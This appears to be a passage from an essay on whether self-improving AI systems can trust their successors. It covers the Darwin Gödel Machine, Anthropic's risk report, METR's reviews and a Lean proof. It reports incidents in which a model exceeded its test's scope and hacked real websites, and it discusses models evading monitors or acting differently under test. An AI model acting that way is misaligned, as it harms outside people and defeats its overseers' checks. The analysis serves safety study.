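In the terms of Theorem 3, sending the program amounts to locking in a refusal to pay. Fine-Grained Fairness requires this to be worth as much as sending an updateless agent that happens to refuse. But locking in the refusal is worth $5, while sending an updateless agent that refuses is worth about $0, because an updateless agent on Bob's side would then almost certainly refuse too.

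Finnveden concludes that a parent of this kind wants its successor to help those whose choices were correlated with the parent's, rather than those whose choices are correlated with the successor's. This result depends on neither side being able to see what the other has sent. If both could, sending the updateless agent would be much better.

The theorem still holds if it is restricted to cases where an early decision to modify and the later decision it replaces are equally good evidence about what others will do. This restriction is substantial when a successor is much more capable than its parent, since the two may resemble quite different sets of agents. Demski and colleagues hope that work on tiling will help explain how powerful AI agents coordinate, and correlations between decisions could matter most among such agents.

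## Self-improving AI systems that test instead of prove

Most self-improving systems that people have built prove nothing about their successors. They test each new version and keep it if it does well enough, and AI companies treat new models in much the same way. If the seven premises describe neither practice, the Löbian obstacle may affect only systems that nobody will build.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

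*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that improves itself by rewriting its own code. The program is a coding agent, made up of a language model and Python code that gives the model instructions and tools. The first version has only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. Rewriting the Python code is itself a programming task, so an agent that gets better at programming should also get better at improving itself.

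The system keeps an archive of every working agent it has produced. One round goes as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive. A high score raises an agent's chances, and having many children already lowers them, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
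4. The system tests the new agent on 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it gets 50 more, and the strongest candidates go on to a total of 200.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

(The numbers of tasks are those for SWE-bench, a set of tasks in existing Python projects.)

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would need a proof that each change was useful. Zhang and colleagues consider such proofs impossible in practice without restrictive assumptions. For example, even a seemingly obvious improvement to a coding agent, such as a tool for running tests, may help in one setup and confuse the agent in another, depending on the language model's training and the task.

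After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language models never changed during a run, so the gains came entirely from the code around them. One new agent could view selected lines of a file instead of the whole file, and others made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best. The improvements carried over to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model the search had not used. With that model, the first agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best one solved 59.5%.

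The Polyglot run also shows that selection can make a successor look better than it is. During the search, the system tested agents on only 50 Polyglot tasks. The best agent solved 38.0% of those tasks but only 30.7% of the full benchmark, while the first agent solved about 14% of both. Picking the highest score from a small sample favours agents that were lucky on that sample, so the drop is probably due to the optimizer's curse, which Yudkowsky encountered in agents that choose by estimated utility.

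Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents. A rule that required every change to raise the score would have rejected them. A Gödel machine could in principle have accepted them, because its target theorem includes the value of later rewrites, but only by proving in advance what they would lead to. The archive makes temporary drops in score less risky because the system can still build on other agents. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and always built on the latest version, one bad change made later improvements harder. When they kept the archive but had the first agent make all the changes, progress soon levelled off.

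Some new agents, however, lost the ability to edit code, and the system discarded them. A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks, and the best agent still fell short of the leading proprietary ones. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of harmful behaviour, but they warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, the process could amplify misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended) from one generation to the next.

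The agent can rewrite much of itself, but not the language model, the benchmark or the loop that picks parents and runs the tests. Later systems have loosened the limit on the loop. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by its clade, the biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. A mediocre agent with excellent descendants can therefore rate as a good parent. This is closer to Schmidhuber's idea of utility, although the evidence still comes from tests.

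Hyperagents, a 2026 system, also makes the procedure for self-modification editable. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), this has brought gains in several domains. An editable procedure also moves these systems closer to the 2013 construction, in which a successor takes over approving its own successors.

### How a company approves its next model

AI companies use their existing models to help build successors. According to a critic's list summarized in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's model Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. People still decide whether to use or release the new models, relying on tests, written risk assessments and outside reviewers.

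In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported on Anthropic's Mythos 5 before its release. The model attempted 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and solved some that every public model METR had tried had failed. METR could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities from these tasks alone. It concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on earlier trends and a little extra information from Anthropic.

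Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes the longer argument. It covers Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model, "Model 2", which Anthropic keeps for internal use. The forum post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* reconstructs the reasoning. The report lists eight ways in which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as copying itself to outside computers or poisoning the training data of future models. For each kind of misalignment, the risk is the product of three factors:

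probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz agrees that the formula is true by definition but points out that it is useful only to someone who can measure its factors. Anthropic gives most of its estimates in words, such as "low" or "very unlikely".

Many of them depend on a single claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning that a model probably could not deliberately undermine the tests and monitors without leaving signs. If this is true, finding no signs of severe misalignment is good evidence that there is none. Anthropic acknowledges that much of the rest of the argument fails if the claim is wrong.

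Anthropic also argues that the new models probably have no severe misalignment, because earlier, weaker models from similar training showed none across a wide range of situations. Similarity is used here as a reason to trust the successor, although it caused the difficulty in the 2013 construction. The argument weakens as the models become more capable, and Anthropic lists sudden changes with scale among the report's limitations.

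Two incidents are evidence about how much the tests and monitors would catch. In the first, the UK AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. Anthropic had not reviewed the records of these runs when it published the Risk Report. The second incident involved one of Anthropic's own evaluations. Mowshowitz notes that models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three cases, and that Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a large review of old records.

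Training can also affect test results. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on them. The Risk Report includes Claude's review of the argument, in which, according to Mowshowitz, Claude raised a similar concern.

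Outside reviewers then examine the company's case. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's assessment. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

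This is a poor basis for tiling, because an approval that depends on the successor being too weak to do much harm cannot extend to a series of successors that keep getting stronger. Eventually the company needs a reason to trust a model that *could* cause a catastrophe, and METR did not find one in the report.

Reviewers have since had more access, as Abdullahi (2026) reported in October in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had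 found most informative. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement, whereas they could check a formal proof themselves by running a proof checker.

### Which premises hold

| Premise | Darwin Gödel Machine | Company approving a model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Beliefs are theorems | No. It relies on test scores and a language model's output | No. It relies on tests, monitoring and judgement |
| 2. Parent and successor use the same theory | Only loosely. They share a language model, which is not a theory | No, though similar training counts as evidence |
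| 3. No action without proof | No | No |
| 4. One fixed, shared goal | Yes, in effect: a high score on the same benchmark | Partly. Anthropic changed two of its risk thresholds between reports |
| 5. Good enough is enough | Partly. Any working agent joins the archive, but high scorers are likelier to become parents | Yes, if the company judges the risk acceptable |
| 6. The successor's actions are unforeseen | Yes | Yes |
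| 7. One rule for successors and other actions | No. A fixed loop decides which agents to keep | No. New models go through a separate review |

Löb's theorem does not apply once premises 1 and 3 are dropped. The parent in the register puzzle had to infer "b is OK" from "the successor has proved that b is OK". The Darwin Gödel Machine instead infers "the new agent will do well on other tasks" from "the new agent solved half the test tasks", which no theorem forbids or supports.

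Premise 6 holds in both columns and is the reason the step is needed. If Anthropic could foresee everything Mythos 5 would do, it would not need monitors. Tests provide a little foresight by showing what the successor does in the cases someone thought to try.

### Uncertain worlds and fixed judges

People who think the 2013 model describes the wrong kind of machine can cite the uncertainty in an AI system's model of the world, as well as the absence of proofs. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Hibbard expects future AI systems to learn models of the world too complex for people to understand. Any proof about what an action will do then starts from probabilities that the system has estimated or its designers have assumed. If those probabilities are wrong, even a flawless proof can lead to a disastrous action. Hibbard considers it difficult to prove ethical properties of AI systems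 and proposes estimating the probability of failure and minimizing it.

Uncertainty about the world does not remove the obstacle by itself, as Fallenstein and Soares showed with their agent. Hibbard's proposal removes it by no longer requiring a theorem. Somebody then has to estimate the probability that a successor will fail, and the successor may be cleverer than whoever judges it. Anthropic attempts a similar estimate in its report, but the report's reviewers did not think it could confidently rule out misalignment.

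Hibbard also argues that AI designs can avoid the mathematical problems of infinite sets by using only finite ones, which are adequate for a finite universe. Finiteness alone does not remove the Löbian obstacle, however, because *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* proves a version of Löb's theorem for proof searches with a length limit. A real successor can search only finitely many proofs, and for any fixed limit on length, T can verify that no proof within the limit ends in 0 = 1, if necessary by checking them all. But checking them all takes far more work than the successor's own search, and a parent with similar resources could not do it.

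A more practical objection is that designers can keep one level of the system fixed. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, no agent has to trust its successor's judgement about later successors, because the same loop evaluates every agent. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring this idea for safety too, using a component that no agent can modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest of the system. The verifier in Amin's interpreter plays a similar role. Keeping one level fixed drops premise 7, which many designers would gladly give up.

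The fixed level has to meet two conditions. First, it must be out of the agents' reach. Zhang and colleagues ran everything in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited outside access, and the agents could change only their own Python code. The boundary is clear in that setup but much less clear for a model with an internet connection, as the UK test showed. Second, the fixed level must remain good enough to evaluate the agents. METR's 38 tasks could not bound the abilities of Mythos 5, and a benchmark can no longer rank agents once they solve nearly everything on it. Whoever then replaces the benchmark or the evaluator is approving a successor to it, so the original question returns at the fixed level.

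### Rare failures and postponed tasks

Yudkowsky never presented the model as a realistic picture of AI, so its lack of realism is not much of a reason to dismiss it. Three of the reasons for studying it still apply when AI systems use tests instead of proofs.

Programs are a natural subject for proof, as Fallenstein and Soares argued, and the Darwin Gödel Machine changes only ordinary code. No proof could establish that a new editing tool will raise the agent's benchmark score, but one might establish that the tool writes only to the file the agent named. Proofs could therefore cover some properties of a new version while tests cover others. Proof helps less when the successor is a new neural network, because very little of its behaviour is written as readable code.

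A long series of changes requires very high confidence in each one, which is hard to get from tests. To be 95% confident that a system fails in fewer than one case in a thousand, testers need about 3,000 consecutive cases without a failure. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests its best agents on 200 cases. Suppose that a line of a thousand versions should have at most a 1% chance of a catastrophic failure, and that each version faces just one dangerous situation. Each version then needs a failure rate below about 0.001%, and establishing this takes about 300,000 tests per version without a failure.

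The UK institute was able to find the problem with 43 runs because it occurred in about a fifth of them. If it had occurred at a rate of one in a thousand, the institute would have had a 96% chance of missing it in 43 runs.

These figures also rest on the assumption that the test cases resemble real use and that the system behaves the same way in both. A model that recognizes a test may behave differently, and Anthropic lists this possibility among the limitations of its report. Proof has an advantage here because a theorem about every input covers the untested ones, whether or not the successor can recognize a test.

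An archive offers some protection that Yudkowsky's calculation leaves out. If a change turns out badly, the system can go back to an earlier version, so errors don't have to accumulate. But this only works if somebody notices the error and the damage is reversible. Restoring an earlier version of Mythos 5 would not undo what the model did to the organizations outside the test.

The third reason is the procrastination paradox, which does not depend on formal logic. If a self-improving system always judged a version by how good the next version was likely to be, every version could spend its time improving its successor, and none would ever do the work. The Darwin Gödel Machine avoids this because it tests every agent on actual tasks and stops after 80 rounds. These features work like the discounted rewards and the deadline that kept proof-based agents from waiting. A company that left a hard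 safety problem for its next model to solve would have neither protection unless it set a deadline.

Löb's theorem does not create an obstacle for these systems, but they still face the underlying question of what entitles an agent, or a company, to rely on the judgement of a successor it cannot predict. METR's review suggests that in 2026 the justification still depended a good deal on the successor's limitations.

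### Seventeen million lines of proof

A 2013 remark by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff now needs correcting. They wrote that proofs about large systems needed human guidance, which made it hard to imagine an agent producing such proofs for itself. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture about prime numbers used earlier as an example of an open problem. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, guiding the approach until the model went beyond that guidance near the end.

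Within a day, other people had checked it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they had to establish:

1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had already examined it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same raw proof.
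3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the proof has 175,187 modules and that its main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. It also reports that one of the independent checkers finished checking the whole proof in less than 28 minutes.

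This is the 2013 design's division of labour on a very large scale. Claude helped to propose the proof, a small fixed program checked it, and nobody had to understand or trust Claude's reasoning. An agent that needs enormous proofs is therefore no longer far-fetched, at least in mathematics.

The verification also contains a small example of a theory relying on something stronger. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they can never accept a false proof. A parent needs a similar general statement about its successor's proofs. But the statement about the checkers holds "relative to set theory", meaning that its proof assumes set theory. By Gödel's theorem, some assumption of this kind is unavoidable.

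A similar certificate for a neural network's behaviour is unlikely soon, even though AI can now find very long proofs. The Riemann hypothesis is a short statement that mathematicians agreed on long before anyone proved it, but nobody has a comparable statement of "this model will not cause a catastrophe". Such a statement would have to define a catastrophe and describe the people, computers and institutions that the model might affect. A checker cannot verify that this description is accurate, so the first item on the communities' list would already fail.

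The network itself is also hard to prove things about. People wrote the proof checkers according to explicit rules, so a proof about a checker can follow those rules one by one. Training produces a network's billions of numbers but no explanation of why the network behaves well. A calculation can establish the network's output for a particular input, but premise 6 rules out this kind of foresight, and each calculation covers only one input. A model that reads 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible inputs.

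Proofs about the software around a network are more realistic. Engineers might prove, for instance, that a sandbox blocks all messages to the internet, whatever the model inside it does. Such a proof would not have prevented the incident in the UK test, because the testers had switched on internet access themselves.
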